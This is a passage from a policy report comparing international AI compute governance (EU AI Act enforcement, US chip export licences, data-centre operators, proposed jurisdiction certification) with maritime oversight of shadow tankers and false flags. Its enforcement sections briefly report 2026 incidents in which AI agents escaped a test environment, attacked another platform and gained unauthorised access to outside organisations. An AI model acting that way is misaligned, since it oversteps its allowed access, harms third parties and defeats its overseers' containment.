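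A fine might have little effect on Tern B, which owns almost nothing. A ban on sales would still hurt its parent company, because Tern would lose the Belgian revenue. Detaining a ship likewise works even if inspectors cannot establish who controls the company that owns it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training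 data and had not taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab 48, so the Commission is already using its powers against providers from outside Europe and the United States.

Two incidents then made oversight more urgent. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

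In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

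By late November the Commission had apparently not used its stronger powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, in which the Commission would follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, such as their compute use, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

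Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can check. It had 140 employees earlier in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 could perhaps evaluate the leading models, since they have far fewer developers to supervise than port authorities have ships. But AI developers have no record from which to judge how likely the Commission is to block a model, comparable to the decades of detentions that shipowners can look up when they decide how much to spend on maintenance.

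### Chips for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

The United States can act earlier than the EU, because a data zone needs chips before anyone can train a model there. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reports that in May 2025 Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund, the first of several hundred thousand planned within five years.

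In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about the size of ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not spell out in its announcement. The department has restricted chips mainly to keep them from China. Nothing in the announcement suggested that the buyers had to check whether developers tested their models for safety, so a Gulf buyer would not necessarily breach its licence if the guest state were lax.

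Enforcement becomes harder once the chips are in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. American export law still applies to them, and the buyer may need permission to resell or move them. The US Commerce Department can demand the promised reports, but its officials need the host government's cooperation to visit the site. They cannot seize the chips there, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contained no kill switch.

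The most useful sanction is to refuse the next delivery. A buyer that has received 35,000 chips and wants several hundred thousand has a strong reason to keep its promises. The United States can also blacklist a company, as it did with Megaspeed, or extend its rules to chips already in use, as it did in November 2026 for capacity rented to Chinese companies. These measures would have less effect on a developer that already had enough chips for its training run and did not plan another.

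### Why shipbuilding states have no such control

A Japanese yard built the *Erika* in 1975. When the tanker sank 24 years later, Japan had no say in who owned it, who had inspected it or which flag it flew. The owner could buy steel and repairs in many countries and needed nothing more from the builder.

Controlling ships through their builders would require several competing states to take part. China, South Korea and Japan build most of the world's merchant tonnage, and an owner refused by one could order from another or buy a used ship. Advanced AI chips come from a much narrower group of suppliers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres outside the United States, found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its hardware. Chips also become outdated much faster than ships, so a developer that wants to stay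 competitive has to keep buying them.

American control over the supply of chips depends on who is in office. In the same week as the Saudi deal, the United States scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration policy that would have limited chip exports to most countries. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States should get its partners to build on American technology. Licensing chips generously means imposing fewer conditions now, but it may strengthen American control later by making Gulf data centres dependent on Nvidia. Refusing licences may lead buyers to develop or adopt other chips, and Richardson and colleagues expect export controls to weaken if foreign companies find substitutes.

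Chip licences can also become part of wider bargains. Before the 2025 deal, according to Computer Weekly, analysts and industry insiders had expected the Global AI Hub Law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted chips. The deals that the two governments celebrated at the investment summit also covered defence and energy. A port officer must cite a defect under a published convention to detain a ship, but the United States can grant or refuse a chip licence for reasons unrelated to how well a data centre is run. Good supervision would therefore not reliably earn a guest state better treatment.

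### The operator's home state

Many data centres have foreign operators. Under the nationality principle, international law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad. The United States could therefore give orders to an American company running a data hall in H, even though the territory belongs to H and B's law applies inside the hall.

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity a state could reach in this way. In 2024 they searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each country, used ordinary searches and industry databases where it found nothing clear, and reviewed the sources by hand. They identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States and together worth $360 billion.

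The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
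| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects in the sample but almost half by value. Their share by value could be from 48 to 84 percent, depending on who operates the projects in the last row. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

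The study also estimates that about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity could be within reach of American law. It starts from a market-research estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States, and adds 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The 76 percent figure is much less reliable than the shares in the table, because the 54 percent comes from a survey of very large data centres, whereas the 48 percent is a share of investment, including projects that companies had only announced. The study probably also missed many Chinese data centres, and it ended before the Gulf chip deals of 2025.

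Operators could be quite useful inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that operators keep records of large customers, verify their identity and activities, and cut off those that break the rules. An operator can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. But it cannot see what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data. Tern B's operator could therefore report a large training run to the United States, but could not say whether Tern was being careful.

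Like RINA, the operator would also be reporting on a customer that pays it. It could face contradictory orders if B's law forbade it to disclose what the United States demanded. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments would have to negotiate such claims with the host state.

Tern could also choose an operator from a state that makes no such demands. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could migrate to laxer jurisdictions unless many states adopt the same oversight. If Tern rented from Humain, Saudi Arabia would be both the operator's home state and the host state. The United States could then act only through Humain's supply of chips.

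### What each state can hold back

| | Port-state control | EU market rules | US chip licences | Operator's home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | A port call, when inspection is due or after a serious event | A model on the EU market, then poor answers or a warning about risk | A request to export chips, or a suspected breach later | A law or order addressed to the operator |
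| What officials can inspect | Ship, crew and documents | Documents, code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Buyer's plans and reports; the site if the host agrees | Operator's records of customers and their computing |
| What they can hold back | The whole ship | Sales in the EU | Further chips | Computing capacity |
| Who bears the delay | Shipowner and cargo owners | Developer and its European customers | Chip buyer, its customers and the chip seller | Developer and operator |

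A developer whose model is barred from the EU can still earn money from it elsewhere, while the owner of a detained ship earns nothing from it. If Tern makes €50 million a month from its model and a fifth of that comes from the EU, a ban would cost it €10 million a month. Tern might accept this loss for a while if meeting the Commission's demands were expensive enough. Meta has already given up part of the European market voluntarily by withholding some of its models there.

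The Commission also has to consider EU citizens. A Belgian importer can usually wait a few days for a detained ship or have another ship bring the goods. A hospital that has built its work around Tern's model may have no ready replacement, and would probably ask the Commission to be lenient.

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all member states, so Tern could not avoid a strict evaluation by entering through Portugal instead of Belgium, as a ship might by choosing a more lenient port nearby. Tern could still sell in other parts of the world, where governments have no shared database of inspected models.

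The EU's powers mainly help against a lax guest state, because they impose duties on developers that the guest state's own law leaves out. Chip licences work better against a lax host, for example one that lets chips leave the country or does not ask who is using them. An operator's home state could help with both problems, but only if it regulated its operators. The American rules of November 2026 are aimed at Chinese customers and would not stop a Canadian company from training carelessly.

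### Models used only inside the company

The AI Act may apply even if Tern never offers its model to anyone and uses it only to design chemicals in its own laboratory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the Union.

If Tern sold the chemicals in Belgium, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to the product. If Tern sold them only in Canada and nobody in the EU was affected, the Act would probably not apply. Even in the Belgian case, the Commission might not know that the model existed, because it cannot tell from a shipment of chemicals how they were designed.

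This limitation does not apply to chip licences or operators, because Tern needs computing capacity whether or not it sells the model. An operator would notice the training run but would have to report it only if some state required it to, and a lax guest state would not.

### Openly released weights

Tern could instead publish the model's weights. Putting a model in a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market, and Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* notes that a model can be general-purpose whether it is released as open weights or through an API. According to Arab 48, open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless they are models with systemic risk.

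The law therefore applies, but the sanction loses much of its effect after the first download. The Commission could order Tern B to withdraw the model, but copies would remain on other people's computers, and Tern B might have no European revenue to lose. Unlike a ship, which a port state can detain again on its next visit, a publisher of weights does not need to return.

Someone else may then modify the model and offer it in Europe. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance treats that person as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. So a European company could offer a slightly altered version without answering for Tern's original training.

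The Commission would do best to act before publication, when an interim order could still keep the weights off the market. It would need advance warning, which a developer in a lightly supervised data zone has little reason to give. Chip controls would also help less once a model is trained, because running it usually takes far fewer chips than training it did.

### Access through a reseller

A Belgian software company could buy access to Tern's model and sell it to hospitals as part of its own product. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. Without that exclusion, Tern would be responsible even if it said it had never done business in Europe.

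If Tern has excluded the EU and the Belgian company sells the model there anyway, the guidelines treat the Belgian company as the provider. The Commission then has a company inside the EU that it can fine or stop from selling the model, and B's law gives that company no defence.

But the reseller may have only an API connection, so it could not hand over the model's weights or explain how Tern trained it. The Commission could keep the product off the market but might still learn little about it. The hospitals and the reseller would be hurt most, and Tern would lose one customer. A reseller aware of this risk might insist on seeing Tern's test results before signing a contract, as oil companies inspect a tanker before hiring it.

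### Harm before any sale

The incidents of 2026 exposed the largest gap, which is that a model under development can attack other people's computers before its developer has sold anything. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigations raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

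Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is easier to defend for a model that the developer later releases in the EU, because its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, than for an experimental model that never goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers, which gives them a reason to answer the Commission's questions whatever a court might decide about the exemption. If Tern had no European customers, it could ignore the letter.

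Port-state control has a similar weakness, because a state can detain a ship only once it is in port. The *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground before it reached a port, and France could do little except deal with the oil. If Tern's half-trained model attacked a hospital in Belgium, the Belgian authorities could open a criminal investigation, but they would need H's help to reach the machines.

H could stop the attack by ordering the operator to disconnect the hall, and the Saudi draft would allow Saudi authorities to act against content at a virtual hub that threatened another state. The United States could give an American operator the same order if its law allowed. A chip licence would be of little use during an attack, because refusing future deliveries does not stop chips that are already running. The operator could act within minutes, but someone would have to notice the attack first. According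 to ECO, Virkkunen said the AI companies themselves had sometimes not known what their agents were doing.

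## The tanker shadow fleet and fraudulent ship registries

Port-state control affects owners whose ships need to call at ports with strict inspections, and since 2022 a large part of the oil trade has not needed those ports. Babel's *Study* (2026) recounts that in December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude at $60 a barrel. Western companies could ship or insure the oil only if it sold at or below the cap. To sell above the cap, Russia needed tankers and insurers from elsewhere, and buyers in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Iran and Venezuela, already under American sanctions, needed much the same.

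The tankers in this trade make up the shadow fleet. The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, uses the term for ships engaged in illegal operations to get round sanctions, avoid safety rules or save on insurance, according to the National Maritime Foundation's *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*. Defence24's *Russia’s shadow fleet* cites an estimate that 72 percent of the ships were over 15 years old. It also cites an investigation that found Western shipping companies had sold about 230 of them.

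Indian and Chinese companies are among the main buyers of the oil. Both countries have port inspectors, but neither government enforces the Western price cap. A tanker that sails between Russia and India without calling at a European port avoids European inspection.

### Two counts of the fleet

The data company S&P Global counted 940 tankers in Russia's shadow fleet, apparently at the start of 2025. This was about 17 percent of all tankers in use, according to Ukrinform's *About 17% of world’s tankers belong to Russia’s shadow fleet*. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker JUN26* (2026) implies a far smaller fleet of about 180, since it reports that three Russian insurers covered at least 44 shadow tankers, or 24 percent of the total.

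S&P and KSE count different things. S&P sorts tankers of at least 27,000 deadweight tons into risk tiers according to who controls them and whether they have carried Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil. According to *The Shadow Fleet*, a pseudonymous newsletter (Beefeater Fella, 2026), KSE counts a ship only if it has no owner, manager or flag from the G7 and its partners, and no cover from the International Group, an association of the leading liability insurers. KSE also seems to include only ships active in the Russian trade at the time. S&P's higher figure is therefore closer to the number of ships available for shadow-fleet work, and KSE's lower figure is closer to the number doing it for Russia in a given period.

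### From open registries to false ones

Many of these tankers first moved to small open registries. Gabon's register more than doubled in 2023, and an estimated 98 percent of its tankers were high-risk ships with no identifiable owner, according to the encyclopaedia article *Russian shadow fleet*. Gabon was a typical lax flag state, giving ships its nationality without knowing who owned them. By May 2026 Cameroon, Russia and Sierra Leone had become the leading flags, together accounting for 62 percent of the shadow tankers in KSE's count.

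The EU, Britain and the United States pressed registries to remove ships under sanctions, and several did. According to a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, summarised in Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026), Barbados and Palau removed all such ships, and Panama cut their number by almost two thirds after May 2025. In February 2026 Cameroon suspended registrations for ships sailing outside its own waters. Other registries took some of the business. Tankers under EU sanctions began using the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in May 2026, according to KSE's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker Jul26* (2026).

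Some owners turned to false flags, claiming the nationality of a state that had never registered the ship or had removed it from its register. Fraudulent registries sell them registration papers without any authority from the state named. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, identified 18 such registries at the end of 2025 and 22 by mid-2026, according to PortNews' *Windward finds 22 fraudulent ship registries* (2026). Zimbabwe, which is landlocked and has no registrar of ships, told the IMO that the tanker *Range Vale* was falsely claiming its flag. The Maritime Executive's *Madagascar and Landlocked Zimbabwe Warn IMO of False Flags* (2026) adds that the ship had also falsely claimed the flags of Comoros and Sierra Leone within about five months.

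Zimbabwe had never agreed to supervise the *Range Vale*, so it was not a lax flag state here, and no other country was supervising the ship as its flag state. Many falsely flagged ships also lack a private surveyor. In a count that IMO circulated before its April 2026 meeting, 356 of 529 such ships had no classification society, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*.

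| Falsely flagged ships | Late 2025 | End of March 2026 | End of June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ships in IMO's database | 470 | 550 | 580 | 587 |
| Tankers using fraudulent registries (Windward) | – | 290 | 275 | – |
| Ships in the Russian shadow fleet (CREA) | 101 | – | 45 | – |

The November figure comes from PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* (2026). Iran is probably why the total kept rising while the Russian number fell by more than half. Windward estimates that about 430 tankers were active in the Iranian trade and that 62 percent of them, or roughly 270, were falsely flagged.

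Many tankers in the Russian trade moved to Russia's own register. CREA counted 107 arrivals between January 2025 and June 2026, of which 87 percent were already under sanctions and 56 percent had previously flown a false flag. It also found that monthly arrivals fell from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. Arrivals then picked up again, with another 86 tankers joining between July and early October, according to Lloyd's List data cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

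Russia has closer ties to its new ships than Gabon had. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) reports that state-controlled Sovcomflot owns about half of them. But these ties have not guaranteed good supervision. In March 2026 an explosion disabled the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz*, which then drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month. Babel reports that Russia did not mount a rescue and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

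### What a warship may do

A ship under a false flag is stateless, so any state's warships may board it on reasonable suspicion. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper* sets out the conditions for this right of visit under Article 110 of the law of the sea convention. The boarding must be carried out by a warship or another authorised government ship or aircraft, outside every state's territorial sea. Officers must check the ship's papers first and may search further only if they remain suspicious. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, its owner can claim compensation.

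The article contains no rule on what happens next. The convention lets any state seize a pirate ship and prosecute the pirates, but has no equivalent provision for stateless ships. One view, found in the American navy's legal handbook, is that any state may apply its own law to a ship that no state protects. The other, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it, is that the boarding state needs a real connection to the ship, such as the nationality of the crew or the true owner. The law professor Nele Matz-Lück, quoted in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port* (2026), points out that the ship and cargo remain private property even if the flag is false. She adds that an EU sanctions listing alone does not justify boarding a ship on the high seas.

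### Boardings from 2025 to December 2026

The table lists the main cases. European states seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Reuters' *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia’s shadow fleet* (2026).

| Ship | Date and boarding state | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiwala* | Spring 2025, Estonia | False Djibouti flag | Detained, later released |
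| *Boracay*, the same ship renamed | Autumn 2025, France | No proof of its claimed Benin registration | Released; a court later convicted the captain in his absence |
| *Skipper* | 10 December 2025, United States | False Guyanese flag, plus an American seizure warrant | Taken into American custody |
| *Centuries* | 20 December 2025, United States | Panama's consent as flag state | Seized |
| *Bella 1*, renamed *Marinera* | 7 January 2026, United States | Alleged statelessness, plus an American warrant | Seized despite a Russian claim of registration |
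| *Al Jafzia*, *Asphalt Star*, *Stellar Ruby* | February 2026, India | Suspected smuggling and changes of identity | Seized |
| *Jin Hui* | May 2026, Sweden | False Syrian flag | Detained; captain arrested |
| *Smyrtos* | 14 June 2026, United Kingdom | Suspected statelessness | Detained off the English coast |
| *Midag* | 13 November 2026, EU mission | False Zimbabwean flag | Allowed to sail on |
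| *Soufia 1* | 1 December 2026, EU mission | No valid flag | Allowed to sail on |

*Centuries* was legally the simplest of the American cases. The Lowy Institute notes that states with open registries often consent to boardings because they have no real connection to the ship. Panama's weak tie to the tanker, a common criticism of flags of convenience, made it easier for the United States to act.

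The *Bella 1* case was much more contentious. The ship had lost its Guyanese registration and was fleeing an American attempt to board it. According to *Interceptions in the high seas*, an article from the Norwegian university UiT, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull on 30 December 2025, and Russia had registered the ship by 1 January. The United States still treated it as stateless. *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says a genuine Russian registration would call the legal basis for the boarding into question.

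Accounts differ on where Britain boarded the *Smyrtos*. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) places the boarding in British territorial waters, while the Duane Morris law-firm note *UK* (2026) places it in international waters in the English Channel. The location matters because the right of visit applies only outside the territorial sea. Inside it, Britain would have had to use its powers as a coastal state. The ship was presented as Cameroonian, but Cameroon had removed it from its register. McGill International Review's *Why Russia’s Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* therefore describes the case as one of the easiest Britain is likely to get.

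Some attempts to stop ships failed. In December 2024 Finland ordered the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, into its waters and detained it on suspicion of damaging undersea cables. A Helsinki court dismissed the prosecution in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction and left the state with €192,722 in defence costs, according to the National Maritime Foundation. Estonia had stronger legal grounds when it tried to stop the *Jaguar* in May 2025, because two registries had removed the ship, but it gave up after Russia sent a fighter jet.

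Even a confirmed false flag often has few consequences. The EU's Mediterranean mission, IRINI, has no port of its own for detained ships, so it depends on member states willing to accept the cost. In 2025, 442 of the nearly 600 Russian tankers then under EU sanctions passed through its area. By early November 2026, IRINI had boarded six ships to check their flags.

### Insurance as a control

A tanker owner needs insurance against oil spills and other damage to third parties. An insurer that may have to pay for a spill has a reason to refuse a dangerous ship, and it can do so anywhere in the world. Sanctions weakened this control by pushing tankers away from the established insurers. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* observes that enforcing the price cap on Russian oil became much harder once Russia had its own ships and services.

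Coastal states now ask passing tankers for proof of insurance. According to the National Maritime Foundation, Britain had questioned more than 600 suspected shadow ships by January 2026, and Estonia more than 500. EU rules now also require ships that are only passing through certain waters to report their insurance. These requests help governments identify ships that may be uninsured, but a state generally has no right to stop a foreign ship outside its territorial sea just because its answer is unsatisfactory. An insurance certificate can also be worthless if the insurer is fake or cannot pay.

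FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman in 2026 and spilled oil. Estimates of the clean-up cost ranged from $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and by September no insurer had come forward. After the *Erika* spill, French courts could at least pursue an Italian classification society and a French oil company.

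### What the measures achieved

Sanctions on individual ships have not stopped the trade. By July 2026 the EU had listed nearly 700 ships and barred them from its ports, but the ban has little effect on owners whose customers are in Asia. According to UNN's *France and Britain are gathering allies in Paris* (2026), the shadow fleet still carries about two thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports, and tankers already under sanctions make nearly 60 percent of all seaborne deliveries.

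The listings had more effect when registries acted on them. Once Panama or Cameroon removed a listed ship, its owner had to find another flag or risk a boarding. This probably explains much of the fall in Russian false flags, since owners had little other reason to abandon them so quickly. The measures have also been expensive for Russia, whose fleet reportedly cost $14 billion to build, though Russia would have spent much of that anyway to evade the price cap.

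But the same pressure pushed ships toward the Russian flag, which protects them better than Gabon's did. Russian warships and aircraft have escorted some of the tankers, and a navy that boards a Russian-flagged tanker cannot plausibly claim the ship is stateless. Removing bad ships from open registries therefore improved those registries but did not make the ships safer.

More boardings are likely, because more than 20 countries agreed in Paris on 4 December 2026 to increase them and share intelligence. Some of these countries also plan national systems for insurance reporting. According to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026), the agreement created no new authority to seize ships, and the United States was not among the published supporters.

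### Which compute users could do without strict markets

Russia's oil trade could leave the strict ports because it had large buyers elsewhere, a supply of used ships, and a government willing to insure and protect them. Few AI developers have comparable advantages.

A government training models for its army or intelligence service could manage without European customers because it would not be selling the models. It could also keep funding the work after a company would have given up. A company could manage without European customers too if it served one large domestic market, served only countries with no rules on AI, or never placed its model on a market with strict rules. Leaving the EU would be harder for Tern, the Canadian developer from the earlier examples, because it would lose a fifth of its revenue.

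AI developers without strict customers would still need chips. An old tanker carries as much oil as a new one of the same size, so Russia could assemble a fleet from ships that Western owners no longer wanted. Old AI chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work, and American companies design most of the best chips. These developers may therefore still depend on a strict supplier. China is the main exception, since it makes its own chips, though less capable ones.

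The users who can most easily do without strict markets also have the least need for a foreign guest state. A government with its own chips and data centres can train models at home under whatever law it likes. It might want a data zone abroad for extra electricity or as a backup, but it would hardly need one to escape regulation.

### Hiding a data centre and hiding its customer

The owner of the *Range Vale* could change the ship's claimed nationality while it kept trading, but a data centre cannot evade authorities this way. ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia would have about 36,000 chips. If each draws a kilowatt, they need 36 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The electricity company has to know where to deliver that power, the chip supplier has a traceable order, and the building will probably be visible in satellite images.

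None of this reveals who is using the data centre or what they are training. Tern could rent the hall through a shell company, and an outside government that had found the building might still not know that Tern was using it or which state's law Tern was operating under. The customer's legal identity, more than the data centre, could change as easily as a ship's flag. The host state can find out who the customer is by questioning the operator, and would be the lax party if it did not ask.

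A false claim to a guest state's law would also have a different effect on land. Suppose the operator in host state H told customers that state B's law applied in its data hall, though B had never agreed to this. H could check with B's government, and H's own law would still apply. Any navy may board a ship sailing under a false flag, but the operator's false claim would give no other state a right to enter the hall. If H refused to act, outside governments would face much the same problem as with a tanker under the Russian flag, and would have to rely on restricting the supply of chips or sanctioning the operator.

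H could also require developers to carry insurance against harm from their models. It would have more leverage over an uninsured developer than Britain has over a tanker passing through the Channel, because it could cut off the developer's electricity. H would still need to check that the insurer could pay, and insurers have little loss data for pricing the risk of a dangerous model.

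## The proposal to certify whole jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify each state's supervision of its AI developers. Other states would restrict trade in AI with states that failed. Without such a system, outside states mostly have to act against one developer, model or chip shipment at a time, because a lax host state would not take steps such as cutting off a careless developer's electricity. The proposal draws on shipping, aviation and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already audit states.

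### From standards to trade restrictions

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues suggest that each state should license companies that train models using more than a certain amount of compute, the development and release of those models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

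Auditors would then check that the state had written the standards into its law and that its regulator could reliably enforce them. A state that passed would receive a certificate. Developers would deal only with their own regulator, so a state with leading AI companies would not have to show those companies' technical secrets to foreign inspectors.

Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. In principle, the import ban would cover the chemicals from Tern's laboratory in the earlier example, but customs officers could enforce it only if they knew about the model behind them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

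Governments often hesitate to punish another state because they bear the burden while others share the benefit. Under one option in the proposal, a state could therefore keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. Penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent them. But if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

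An import ban might also face a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its panels consider how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is available. Trager and colleagues expect restrictions based on agreed standards to pass this test if they actually reduce the risks.

### Proposals since 2023

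As of December 2026, no government appears to have set up such an organisation, but researchers have developed parts of the idea. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international agency to certify national rules, backed by an agreement that would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

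Belfield proposes building the agency from the network of government AI safety institutes, which already existed in 2024 and had members including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU's AI Office. These institutes test models but do not certify each other's governments, so most of the work would still need to be done.

Other proposals focus on the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a worldwide registry in which manufacturers would report production and sales, with surprise audits and market bans for those that broke the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests building tamper-resistant controls into the chips, which would apply wherever the chips were used. Either measure could help an auditor check a host state's claims about its data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a looser arrangement without a formal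 treaty, in which states would agree on common rules and review each other's compliance.

### How IMO audits flag states

The International Maritime Organization has audited its member states since 2006. The audits were voluntary at first but became compulsory on 1 January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, after governments amended the main conventions on safety, crew training and pollution. Auditors nominated by governments examine how well a state carries out its duties as a flag, port and coastal state. The state must then draw up a plan to correct any shortcomings they found and report on its progress.

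The public learns little about the audit results. IMO releases only as much of a report as the audited state authorises, although one designated person in each member state can read the reports on other members. IMO also issues summaries of the lessons from several audits, but these do not name the states.

IMO (2026) announced in August that it had finished the first compulsory round of audits, covering 168 states, or 94 percent of its members. The round took more than ten years. An AI certificate valid for that long would span several generations of models and chips. The second round starts in July 2027 and will add continuous monitoring and focus more on the states that pose the greatest risk.

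IMO cannot punish a state that does badly in an audit. Trager and colleagues say that port states can do so by refusing or detaining its ships, but they overstate the role of the audits when they describe IMO as a central clearing house for the information port states need. European port officers rate flags by their own records of detained ships. A ship can count as low risk only if IMO has audited its flag state, but nearly every flag state now meets that condition. The maritime audit is therefore a reasonable model for examining a state, but the penalties would have to come from elsewhere.

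### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses in this area. The grey list is for countries that are working with the FATF to correct them, and the blacklist is for those that are not. The FATF calls on other states to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries. In February 2021, the grey list had nineteen countries, including Panama and the Cayman Islands, and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

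FATF makes no formal call for countermeasures against grey-listed countries, but banks may drop customers there to save compliance costs, and investors may treat the listing as a sign of risk. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates the effect using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical technique, to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP when FATF listed a country.

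*Do Warnings Change Behavior* found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. It also compared inflows just before and just after FATF's announcements, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. That comparison makes it less likely that the country's existing problems caused the whole decline, so the lower range is probably safer to rely on. Some older studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect. In their own analysis without the full set of controls, inflows recovered after the initial fall.

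Even the lower estimates are large for a penalty that no government formally imposes. But banks react to the grey list because money-laundering rules make risky customers expensive for them. A hospital buying access to an AI model has no similar reason to care where the developer trained it. A list of lax AI jurisdictions could not have much effect until the states where AI is sold required buyers or sellers to check where a model was trained.

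### An aviation rating

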